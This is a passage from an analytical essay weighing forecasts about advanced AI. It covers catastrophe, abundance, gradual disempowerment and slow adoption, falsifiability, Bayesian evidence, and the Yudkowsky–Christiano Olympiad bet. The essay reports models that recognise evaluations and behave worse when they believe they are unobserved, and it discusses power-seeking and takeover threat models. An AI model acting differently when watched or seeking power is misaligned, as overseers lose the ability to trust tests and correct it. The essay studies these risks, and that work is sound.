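Slow growth in capability should help, but only if people can see the failures. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested in some of Anthropic's evaluations. A test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it. If a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is testing it, a company may fix every problem it sees and still miss the most serious one.

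Companies also have to be willing to fix the problems they find. A safer system may cost more or do less, and a cautious company may lose customers to less careful competitors. But accidents can change what the public will accept. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States and elsewhere, perhaps by more than was sensible.

The one-try premise is therefore strongest if capability jumps suddenly or if models hide their goals until they can win. If neither happens, there would still be a first dangerous system, but the Mars comparison would fit it badly because developers should get many tries with systems only slightly weaker.

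### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) made a similar argument about systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

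| What happens by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
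| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The first row is a claim about capability, the last is a claim about value, and the four in between are claims about effects. Those four lower the figure from 65% to 5.4%.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

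Some people object to the method of multiplying the probabilities of successive premises, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One problem is that a forecaster may fail to imagine a world where the earlier premises are true. For example, learning that unsafe systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage should make us more pessimistic about stopping the next ones. If Carlsmith underestimated this effect, and his third, fourth and fifth figures should have been 60%, 80% and 60%, the product would be 14%.

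Another problem is that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Six premises that each deserve 99% have a 94% chance of all being true. Someone who never goes above 90% will get 53%, and even less if they split the same argument into more steps. The conclusion could also come true even if a premise is false. For example, someone could build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

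Carlsmith lists all three problems. He tested the second by rewriting the argument with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, as he acknowledges, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and wanted his answers to agree. He would add a percentage point or two to allow for the third problem.

He also makes the opposite point, that when an argument has few premises, it can be hard to see how many things have to go wrong. "AI will kill everyone" is a single premise, but that doesn't make it more likely. He suspects a bias toward alarm, since most of the people he talks to about AI risk chose the subject because it worried them. Multiplying the probabilities is useful because it shows where two people disagree, but small differences in the final number mean very little.

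### Abundance: a century of biology in a decade

Amodei also wrote the best-known argument for a good outcome, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and predicts that it would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

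He thinks more than half of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year. Most of them are tools, such as gene editing or better microscopes, that make many later discoveries possible. If powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

The crucial premise is that such discoveries depend mainly on talent, and Amodei gives several reasons to believe it. The same few researchers often make more than one. Many discoveries could have come much earlier. For instance, biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Successful projects have often been small and poorly funded. And since many discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could work on them at the same time.

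He accepts the limits on skill described above, including missing data and slow experiments, and adds that people and laws also slow progress. For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year. But he argues that clinical trials would cause less delay than people expect, because most are long only because they have to detect the small benefits of mediocre drugs. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months.

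The case for talent partly relies on hindsight. We remember that CRISPR was once neglected, but not the thousands of neglected ideas that led nowhere. Researchers in the 1980s couldn't have known which bacterial oddity was worth studying. This doesn't refute Amodei, because a million brilliant researchers could investigate far more oddities, but they would need many laboratories.

Amodei's individual predictions also vary in strength. Deaths from cancer have already been falling by about 2% a year, so eliminating most cancer would only require speeding up an existing trend. His suggestion that people might live to 150 is weaker. He calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, but much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, a gain that can't be repeated. He concedes that slowing ageing would need different methods. These would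 be hard to test quickly because their results take decades to appear.

### Explosive growth and weak links

Economists ask whether the gains could extend to the whole economy. In a standard model, workers use machines to produce output, and people invest part of the output in more machines. With a fixed number of workers, each new machine adds less than the last, so growth from investment slows. If AI can do any job, however, people can invest in AI workers as well as machines. Some of these AI workers are researchers, whose inventions make everything else more productive. People can then invest the added output in still more AI workers and machines, which can lead to further growth.

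A simple way to express this is to let the growth rate increase with the size of the economy:

g = g0 · (Y/Y0)^φ.

Here Y is output, Y0 is output at the start, g0 is the starting growth rate and φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If φ is zero, growth is constant. If it is positive, the growth rate after t years is

g(t) = g0 / (1 − φ · g0 · t).

With g0 at 3% and φ at 0.5, growth reaches 6% after 33 years and 30% after 60. Output becomes infinite after 67 years, which is impossible, so the model must fail at some point, though perhaps only after a period of extraordinary growth.

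In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for such growth. They concluded that growth could plausibly accelerate about tenfold if AI could replace human labour across the economy, but that nobody should be very confident of this.

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti make the best-developed objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which treats production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weak links. Markus' Academy's summary of a conversation with them, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), reports that automation accounts for around half of past growth in their model. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from workers, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. On individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity.

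These estimates are preliminary. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reprints the abstract of an earlier draft, which compared machines with a slightly different measure and found a gap of at least 5 points.

Past automation raised growth a great deal without making it explode. To see why, consider an economy whose tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output then follows Amdahl's law, with the automated tasks' share of spending replacing their share of the work. An infinite supply of something that makes up 2% of spending raises output by only 2%. Almost all the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

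The forecasts differ enormously, even when they come from the same model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites an early draft by Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers. At that rate an economy doubles in under six years. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

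Weak links thus affect when an explosion might happen more than whether it could. If we assume AI can do nearly all cognitive work, many of the weak links disappear, and the argument then depends on physical work, energy and the law. The growth models can't predict how long those would take to change, because forecasters largely assume the pace of automation.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm. A useful economy needs every link to work, so an attacker can do damage by breaking just one. AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to output and still let a criminal hack the financial system.

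### What else abundance requires

*Machines of Loving Grace* assumes that things go well. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes how they might not. He imagines the same country of geniuses appearing around 2027 and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

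The geniuses might have hostile goals. Even if they are obedient, a terrorist could use them to make a biological weapon. Few people now have both the desire to kill millions and the skill to do it, but Amodei fears that AI will give everyone the skill. A dictator or a company could also use the geniuses to seize power. Even if none of this happens, AI could cause mass unemployment or change society too fast for people to cope.

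Amodei suggests that the economy could grow by 10 to 20% a year while half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear within one to five years. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, and workers moved to jobs that needed different ones. But he expects AI to be good at the jobs displaced workers would move to as well.

Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, people can specialise in the work where their disadvantage is smallest and trade with AI for the rest. A lawyer may hire a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because her own time is worth more in court. Amodei accepts the principle but doubts that it guarantees a decent wage. If AI is thousands of times as productive as a person, even a small cost of dealing with people could exceed what they contribute.

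The argument for abundance therefore depends on more than capability. Amodei's evidence suggests that highly capable AI could produce cures and wealth, but people would share in these benefits only if the systems follow instructions, nobody uses them to seize power, and governments or owners pass on some of the gains. Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act decisively. He also runs a company that sells AI, and says he long avoided talking about the benefits partly because doing so can look like propaganda.

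### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the third argument, that people could lose control of civilisation one reasonable decision at a time, without any AI rebelling or any dictator seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well. One reason is that people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they think the more important reason is that the systems need people in order to function. We have never seen the systems operate without human work, so we underestimate how much this dependence protects us.

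In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Most people have money to spend because their work is useful, and their spending determines what businesses produce. If AI does the work, that money goes to whoever owns the AI. Similarly, states educate their citizens and give them rights partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to everyone else.

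Culture has a comparable safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them. If AI systems could keep spreading the ideology, it could do much more harm before it disappeared.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that nobody could easily refuse to take part. A company that insists on human decisions will lose to a faster one that doesn't. Voters might demand protection, but AI companies could spend their growing profits on influencing governments and public opinion, and each loss of human influence makes the next harder to prevent.

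The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people become richer but control a shrinking share of a much larger economy. In the absolute case, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, several years of rising wages wouldn't prove that the danger had passed.

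One objection is that people can lose their jobs and still keep what they own. Retired people do little paid work, yet they collect pensions and vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one even though the state could have relied on oil money. Many other oil states are autocracies, so wealth that doesn't depend on citizens is clearly a danger, but strong institutions seem able to survive it. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. There has not yet been a country that needed hardly any of its people to work.

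The argument about competition also depends on how large the advantage is. If firms run entirely by AI start with 1% of an economy and grow at 13% a year, while firms with human managers grow at 3%, the AI firms will account for half of the economy after about 50 years. If the AI firms grow at 6% instead, it will take about 160 years. Governments would have plenty of time to notice, although laws against the faster firms would have to work in every country that mattered.

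Another objection is that obedient AI could help people avoid this outcome. An owner could ask their AI to warn them before they give up too much control, and governments could use AI to negotiate and monitor treaties. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems isn't enough, because each company's AI would help that company win the race and none would be assigned to stop it. That seems right if nobody builds institutions to stop the race, but they haven't shown that nobody would. They admit they have no concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process, but that doesn't show that no plan could work.

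*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this argument and similar ones for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could lead to riots, strikes or the election of a government that bans new data centres. A war over chips could also stop progress. The gradual loss of power might then end early, or it might turn into a sudden crisis, which the scenario was not supposed to require.

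The last premise is about value. Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life gets worse. Aaronson, who would accept rule by a kind AI, would presumably disagree. The absolute version doesn't depend on who is right, since people who can't afford food are badly off on any view.

### Slow change that institutions can manage

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will resemble electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, with people in control.

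"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to use those products well. The later stages have their own limits on speed. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but didn't become much more productive until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. In medicine and other fields where mistakes kill people, regulators and professionals have good reasons to move slowly.

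Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A very capable system has little power if nobody gives it access to a bank account or a laboratory. Companies already control risky machines and employees with audits, permissions and emergency stops, and could do the same with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of such supervision. Because they expect the change to be gradual, they prefer policies that make society more resilient over those that restrict AI in advance.

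The gap that Demirer and colleagues found between the amount of code developers write and the software they release fits this picture. So does the long delay in most economic models. But the argument holds only if adoption stays slow even when AI is extremely capable, and Amodei gives several reasons why it might not. He agrees that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but points out that enterprises are adopting it much faster than any earlier technology. Start-ups can help the slow ones or take their customers. Capable AI could also plan its own introduction, write the connecting software and train the staff, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factory.

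Slow adoption in hospitals also doesn't slow adoption inside AI companies, where the staff are experts, few regulators intervene and the work is mostly software. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might be one or two years from building its successors without help. If so, capability could rise very quickly while most of the economy looked normal.

A more serious problem is that harm depends less than benefits do on widespread adoption. Electricity improved productivity only when many factories used it well. A terrorist with a capable AI doesn't need anyone else to adopt it, and one careless company could release a dangerous system while more cautious companies were still running trials. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have AI too, and that practical obstacles limit terrorists as well as hospitals. That answer is reasonable for ordinary crime but much less reassuring for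 a contagious biological weapon, where a single failure of defence could be enough.

They could also be right about the pace but wrong that people will stay in control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that could take decades and look normal throughout. Slow change would give institutions more time to respond, but only those that notice the problem and want to solve it would use that time.

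### Why one capability curve fits all four

The table separates what each argument assumes about machines from what it assumes about people.

| Argument | Premises about machines | Premises about institutions, ownership and pace |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Training leaves unintended goals, and capable systems seek power | Companies deploy unsafe systems, and nobody corrects them in time |
| Abundance | Systems can run research and do as they are told | Regulators allow rapid use, and the gains reach most people |
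| Gradual disempowerment | AI can replace people in nearly every role | Competition rewards handing over control, and states and markets stop needing citizens |
| Normal technology | People can limit what a capable system is able to do | Adoption takes decades, and institutions adapt as it happens |

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on claims about machines, because they think no institution could control a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues rely mostly on claims about institutions, and their argument works even if every AI obeys its owner. Ownership also matters in the argument for abundance, because the same obedient system could make everyone rich if many people own it, or make most people powerless if only a few do.

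The pace of change plays a different role in each argument. A sudden rise in capability leaves less time to learn from failures, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Fast adoption would bring the cures Amodei predicts sooner, but also the unemployment he fears. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on institutions responding more slowly than businesses change. Amodei worries about that too, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares politics to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think slow institutions help keep the change manageable.

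A curve of time horizons or benchmark scores contains almost none of this information. It can rise in the same way whether a system is aligned or only appears to be, whether one firm owns it or a thousand do, and whether hospitals adopt it in two years or thirty.

Carlsmith's numbers show how much his forecast depends on other premises even once capability is granted. If it were certain that people could build his dangerous kind of system by 2070, and nothing else changed, his estimate would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. He had probably also changed his mind about some of the later premises when he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the same certainty about capability and hardly change their estimate of the risk.

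The outcomes can also follow one another. Adoption might be slow for ten years, then bring a boom with rising wages, and end with people owning very little of what the machines produce. Observers in the first decade would accurately describe AI as a normal technology, and those during the boom would accurately report abundance, but both would be wrong about where it was leading.

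## Whether present evidence can tell the forecasts apart

The arguments for catastrophe, abundance, gradual disempowerment and slow change all fit the same capability curve. If all other present evidence fits them equally well, more such evidence won't show which is right. Barnett and colleagues make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which they call unfalsifiable. The resulting dispute is about both AI and what it takes to test a forecast.

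### A theory about machines that nobody has built

Barnett and colleagues think a theory about how training gives machines their goals should predict something about the machines companies have already trained. They agree that asking for an example of a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. But if the theory's only predictions concern future superintelligence, no result available now could count against it.

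Some critics think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory most naturally implies that AI systems would be scheming by now. Millions of people use these systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and companies keep giving the systems new tools. Yet people rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly, and systems with many different goals could sound that way. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could cast suspicion on anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without a specific sign of malice.

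The cookie comparison is less helpful than it looks. We trust the colleague because we know from long experience that people hardly ever poison their workmates, and we have no such record for machines far more capable than we are. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares can't count a scheming model as evidence for their theory unless they count a model that doesn't scheme as evidence against it, even if only weak evidence. Likewise, anyone who has become more afraid of catastrophe because of what recent models do is justified only if some other behaviour would have made them less afraid.

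Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about AI risk long before today's language models existed, foresaw neither those models nor how easy it would be to make them behave well. They add that whenever new evidence seemed to count against the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares said the theory had always allowed for it.

One defence is that the argument is logical and doesn't need experiments. A reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Humans, for example, stopped having as many children as possible only once they were capable enough to separate what they wanted from what evolution had selected for. The reader added that if a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, that is enough reason to worry that a superhuman model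 might find it too. This is a fair case for taking the risk seriously, but the reader claimed only that such behaviour is plausible, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires it to be nearly certain.

Other defenders say an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. A chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without foreseeing any of its moves, and climate scientists can forecast the average temperature decades ahead without knowing next month's weather. Critics answer that such forecasts still imply something about the years in between. A climate model that covers 2100 also covers 2040, and an astronomer who predicts a collision can say where to point a telescope next week. We are confident about chess because we have seen people lose thousands of games to computers, and because the rules allow only one winner. Defenders and critics disagree about whether humanity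 and AI will be in a contest like that.

### Who has to prove what

The Swedish mathematician Häggström described a related mistake in a 2017 blog post. Popper had stressed that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Häggström uses the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who sees a similar asymmetry in every dispute, places the whole burden of proof on the side they dislike, and assumes their own side is right until someone supplies that proof.

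Two colleagues criticised Häggström at a seminar for worrying about superintelligence. He set out two hypotheses in response. Either superintelligence is too hard for human technology to reach by 2100, or it is within reach if progress continues unhampered. His colleagues assumed the first was true until somebody built a superintelligence, but an opponent could just as well assume the second until somebody found an insurmountable obstacle. Häggström thinks both assumptions are arbitrary.

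One of the colleagues compared the worry to the fear that CERN's particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that this was very unlikely, but that nobody had done comparable work for AI and critics of AI risk had only a hunch that the probability was small.

Häggström's two hypotheses concern capability, where it is reasonable to begin without a strong preference. Catastrophe is a more specific claim, and treating it fairly doesn't mean giving it even odds. But his point that a lack of proof is not a reason to believe the opposite still applies. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 1% should explain that number, as should someone who says 99%.

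### Testing one theory against another

Some people who expect catastrophe go further and deny that a theory can be unfalsifiable on its own. In their view, an observation tests one theory against another when the two predict different things. If the theory that AI will kill everyone makes the same predictions for the next few years as the theory that it won't, neither is more testable, and it would be unfair to call only one of them unfalsifiable.

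They also feel that critics have unfairly changed the standard for judging their forecast that AI would become powerful and general and would then kill everyone. At first, most people denied both parts. As AI improved, many critics accepted the first part and began calling the second unfalsifiable.

Defenders of the disaster forecast deserve credit for its claim that AI would become more capable, which is coming true. Progress in AI makes it more likely that AI will reach a given level of capability. By itself, though, it is weak evidence about what happens afterwards, because someone who always expected powerful AI and no disaster would have predicted the same progress.

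A more basic objection is that two opposing views need not be equally testable. Suppose someone believes that a large unknown animal lives in Loch Ness. Catching it would refute the doubters, but failing to catch it wouldn't refute the believer. In the ordinary sense, the doubters' theory is falsifiable and the believer's isn't. A defender of equal testability can reply that the believer must expect some chance of a catch, so each failed attempt counts slightly against the animal's existence, and enough of them would amount to a refutation.

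Both sides are right, because they mean different things by "testable." Ordinarily it means that an observation could contradict a theory outright, while the comparative definition requires only that an observation would make one theory more credible than another. Few theories about the future are testable in the ordinary sense, since most allow for bad luck. The comparative definition is more useful, but applying it requires forecasters to say how likely they think an event is, and many haven't.

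### Forecasts of abundance

Optimistic forecasts can be just as hard to test. Amodei's forecast for biology covers only the years after powerful AI arrives, so if no great cures appear next year, his supporters can say that AI isn't powerful enough yet. Some models of explosive economic growth predict decades of fairly ordinary growth beforehand, and people who expect no explosion predict the same for those decades.

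The other two arguments have the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people could grow richer while they lose influence, so several good years would be consistent with both gradual disempowerment and lasting prosperity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but we would also see slow adoption today if AI were not yet capable enough to spread quickly.

Barnett and colleagues' theory is also flexible. They expect AI systems to misbehave and companies to fix the problems in later versions, so a new failure doesn't refute them. But if they are right, a known fault should become rarer from one version to the next, and people can check whether it does.

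Optimists sometimes make predictions with earlier deadlines. Amodei suggested that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, a prediction that will have failed if most of those jobs still exist in the early 2030s. We would learn from that result about the speed of automation, but very little about whether AI will cure diseases or whether people will share in the wealth.

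### How weak evidence adds up

Bayes' rule says how much an observation should change someone's mind. For two hypotheses H1 and H2 and a piece of evidence E, it is

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2).

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however dramatic the evidence is. A startling benchmark score therefore can't help us choose between forecasts of catastrophe and abundance if both made it equally probable.

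Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 1% chance, which is odds of 1 to 99. They then see ten independent pieces of evidence, each 1.1 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Together, these multiply the odds by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, which raises the probability to only about 2.6%. It would take 49 such pieces to raise it above 50%. A single piece of evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if catastrophe is coming would raise it from 1% to 91%.

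The pieces of evidence also have to be independent. If ten news reports describe the same experiment, they count as one piece, and the 1% becomes 1.1%.

The rule also shows what is wrong with a theory that allows everything. Suppose a bold theory assigns an event a 90% chance of happening by 2030, and a vague one assigns it 50%. The odds shift toward the bold theory by a factor of 1.8 if the event happens, and toward the vague one by a factor of 5 if it doesn't. The bold theory can lose much more than it can gain, but a vague theory that assigns 50% to everything gains ground only when its rivals' predictions are wrong. This is a fairer version of the complaint about explaining everything after the fact, since it doesn't require refuting a theory outright.

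Two people who agree on every likelihood ratio can still disagree for a long time. After seeing the same ten pieces of evidence, someone who started at 90% will reach 96%, while someone who started at 1% will reach 2.6%. Only strong evidence, or a lot of weak evidence, can make their starting points unimportant.

### Rival theories with a shared past

A 2026 essay argues that estimates of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe may always depend on forecasters' starting points. Its author calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because routine observations of asteroids correct everyone's estimates. The essay argues that the chances of an AI catastrophe and an AI utopia are not canonical.

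The author imagines reasoners with unlimited computing power and perfect logic. They prefer simple explanations, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. Each extra bit of length halves an explanation's starting probability. But the length depends on the programming language, and the author compares worldviews to languages. Someone used to thinking about machines' goals can describe an AI takeover briefly, but needs a long translation to describe institutions keeping AI in check. For someone used to thinking about institutions, the reverse might be true.

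Suppose takeover stories are 10 bits shorter than stability stories in one language and 10 bits longer in the other. The reasoner using the first language starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the takeover stories, and the reasoner using the second starts with the same odds against them. If catastrophe has an 80% chance in the takeover stories and a 2% chance in the stability stories, the first reasoner estimates a 79.9% chance of catastrophe and the second estimates 2.1%. When both groups of stories predict the same events up to the present, observing those events can't bring the two estimates closer together.

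The author doesn't conclude that all estimates are equally good, because the difficulty of translating one language into the other limits how far the starting odds can differ. Similar worldviews should therefore produce similar estimates.

New evidence may also push people in opposite directions. In the essay's example, a company releases a model that finds many previously unknown security flaws in software. Someone worried about takeover could see a dangerous new skill, while someone who trusts institutions could see flaws that defenders will now repair. Suppose two camps are 20 steps apart and each new piece of evidence moves them one step closer together or one step further apart. If 40% of the evidence moves them apart, they will meet after about 100 pieces on average, and if 49% does, after about 1,000. If more than half does, they will tend to drift apart permanently.

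These calculations show what would happen if the theories predicted the same past, or if evidence divided the camps, but the essay doesn't establish either condition from actual forecasts. It uses Bostrom and Yudkowsky as examples of people with different frameworks, but says that neither has a formal model like the ones in the argument. Real people can also learn to think in each other's terms, while each of the essay's ideal reasoners keeps its language forever.

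### Why nobody can observe a permanent loss

The essay also argues that no finite stretch of history can prove a loss is permanent, and most definitions of existential catastrophe include permanence. A loss is permanent only if humanity never recovers from it, and a dictatorship that has lasted 500 years might still fall in the 501st.

The same problem affects computer simulations of the future. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from them, someone has to write a rule that labels each simulated history a catastrophe or not. The rule has to stop after a finite time, so it will mislabel some histories in which people recover later. The author connects this with the halting problem, the proven result that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A more accurate rule needs more built-in assumptions, and the author argues that people have to supply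 these because no calculation will produce them.

Extinction is an easier case because we know from biology that humans won't return once they are all dead, so we can call the loss permanent without observing the whole future. Permanence is harder to establish for dictatorships, collapsed economies and gradual disempowerment, where recovery is always conceivable.

The probability that a loss is permanent can be meaningful even though no one can observe permanence. A gambler who starts with one coin, and in each round has a 60% chance of winning another and otherwise loses one, has exactly a one in three chance of never going broke. No finite number of rounds could confirm that a particular gambler is safe forever, but anyone who knows the rules can calculate the probability. People disagree about the equivalent rules for AI, and the disagreement is harder to resolve because forecasters can't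 wait to see which losses were permanent and then improve their methods.

### An approaching meteor

A reader of the essay objected with a thought experiment. On a planet that no meteor has ever hit, astronomers see an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They have never observed such a collision, but they know enough physics to work out their chance of extinction, so it would be absurd to call it unknowable.

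The reader thought the same was true of AI. People who argue about AI doom rely on beliefs about algorithms, economics and politics, and there is an enormous amount of evidence about all three. A perfectly patient reasoner could use it to settle the question.

The author agreed that astronomers could predict a meteor strike even if such an event were new to the planet, because they can test their theory of gravity on every other object in the sky. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself, and more computing power wouldn't help a reasoner choose between theories without evidence that separates them. A theory can also be right about algorithms and economics in general while its additional claim about catastrophe remains untested.

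That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because disagreement about mechanisms doesn't have to last. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move and what could move them. In the 1960s, measurements of magnetism in the sea floor convinced most of them that continents do move, because that theory clearly predicted the pattern and the rival theory didn't.

Forecasts also have parts that can be examined separately. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about how guests on a popular podcast discuss AI risk, sorts their differences into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgements. Some of the factual and causal differences can be investigated now, such as whether training leaves models with goals their developers didn't intend, or how quickly companies notice dangerous faults. The answers won't settle the whole dispute, but some will probably favour one forecast over another,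 at least slightly.

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to choose an early warning sign together. They might agree, for example, that a catastrophe would come only after an AI had illicitly acquired computing resources worth $100 million. They would also have to agree beforehand on the direction in which everyone should revise their forecasts if that happened. Suppose the pessimists' theory gives such an event a 50% chance by 2030 and the optimists' theory gives it 5%. Seeing it by then would favour the pessimists' theory by a factor of 10, and not seeing it would favour the optimists' theory by a factor of 1.9. Attempts to find such tests have had mixed success.

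### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, looked for predictions on which they differed. Yudkowsky named several developments that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth. But Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when the end of the world was already close, so he would have little time to use the winnings.

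Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. They estimated the chance that an AI built before the contest would be good enough for a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), where he also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

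They bet what Christiano called epistemic credit, measured in bits, rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log2(16/8), or 1 bit, because he had thought the event twice as likely. If none did, Christiano would gain log2(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. In a simple scheme for weighting experts, one bit would double Yudkowsky's influence relative to Christiano's.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-level result on the International Math Olympiad. According to the company's description, quoted in Willison's (2025) *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, an experimental language model worked on that year's problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to the conditions in Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had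 promised to concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough problems for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved as yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

The bet was well designed in some ways. It had a deadline, a clear event and two stated probabilities, and Christiano said in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI capability, from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3.

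But the bet tested very little of what the two men disagreed about. Christiano warned beforehand that it was mostly about his intuition in a field he had never worked in. It barely tested trend extrapolation, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. It also barely tested whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because developers had invested little in proving theorems by machine.

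One reader thought doubling Yudkowsky's influence would be far too much, because neither man had spent long on the question, and suggested increasing it by about 5%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Another reader believed most people working in deep learning would have given a higher figure than Yudkowsky's 16%. If so, the gold medal supported the field's ordinary opinion at least as much as it supported his theory. After the result, one commenter had lost track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement.

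The connection with catastrophe is weaker still. A hard takeoff matters mainly because it supports the claim that developers get only one try. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 40% chance with a hard takeoff and 10% without one. If they raised their probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, as Christiano expected to, their probability of catastrophe would rise from 19% to 25%. It would rise less for someone who doubts that a hard takeoff would be so dangerous.

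### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

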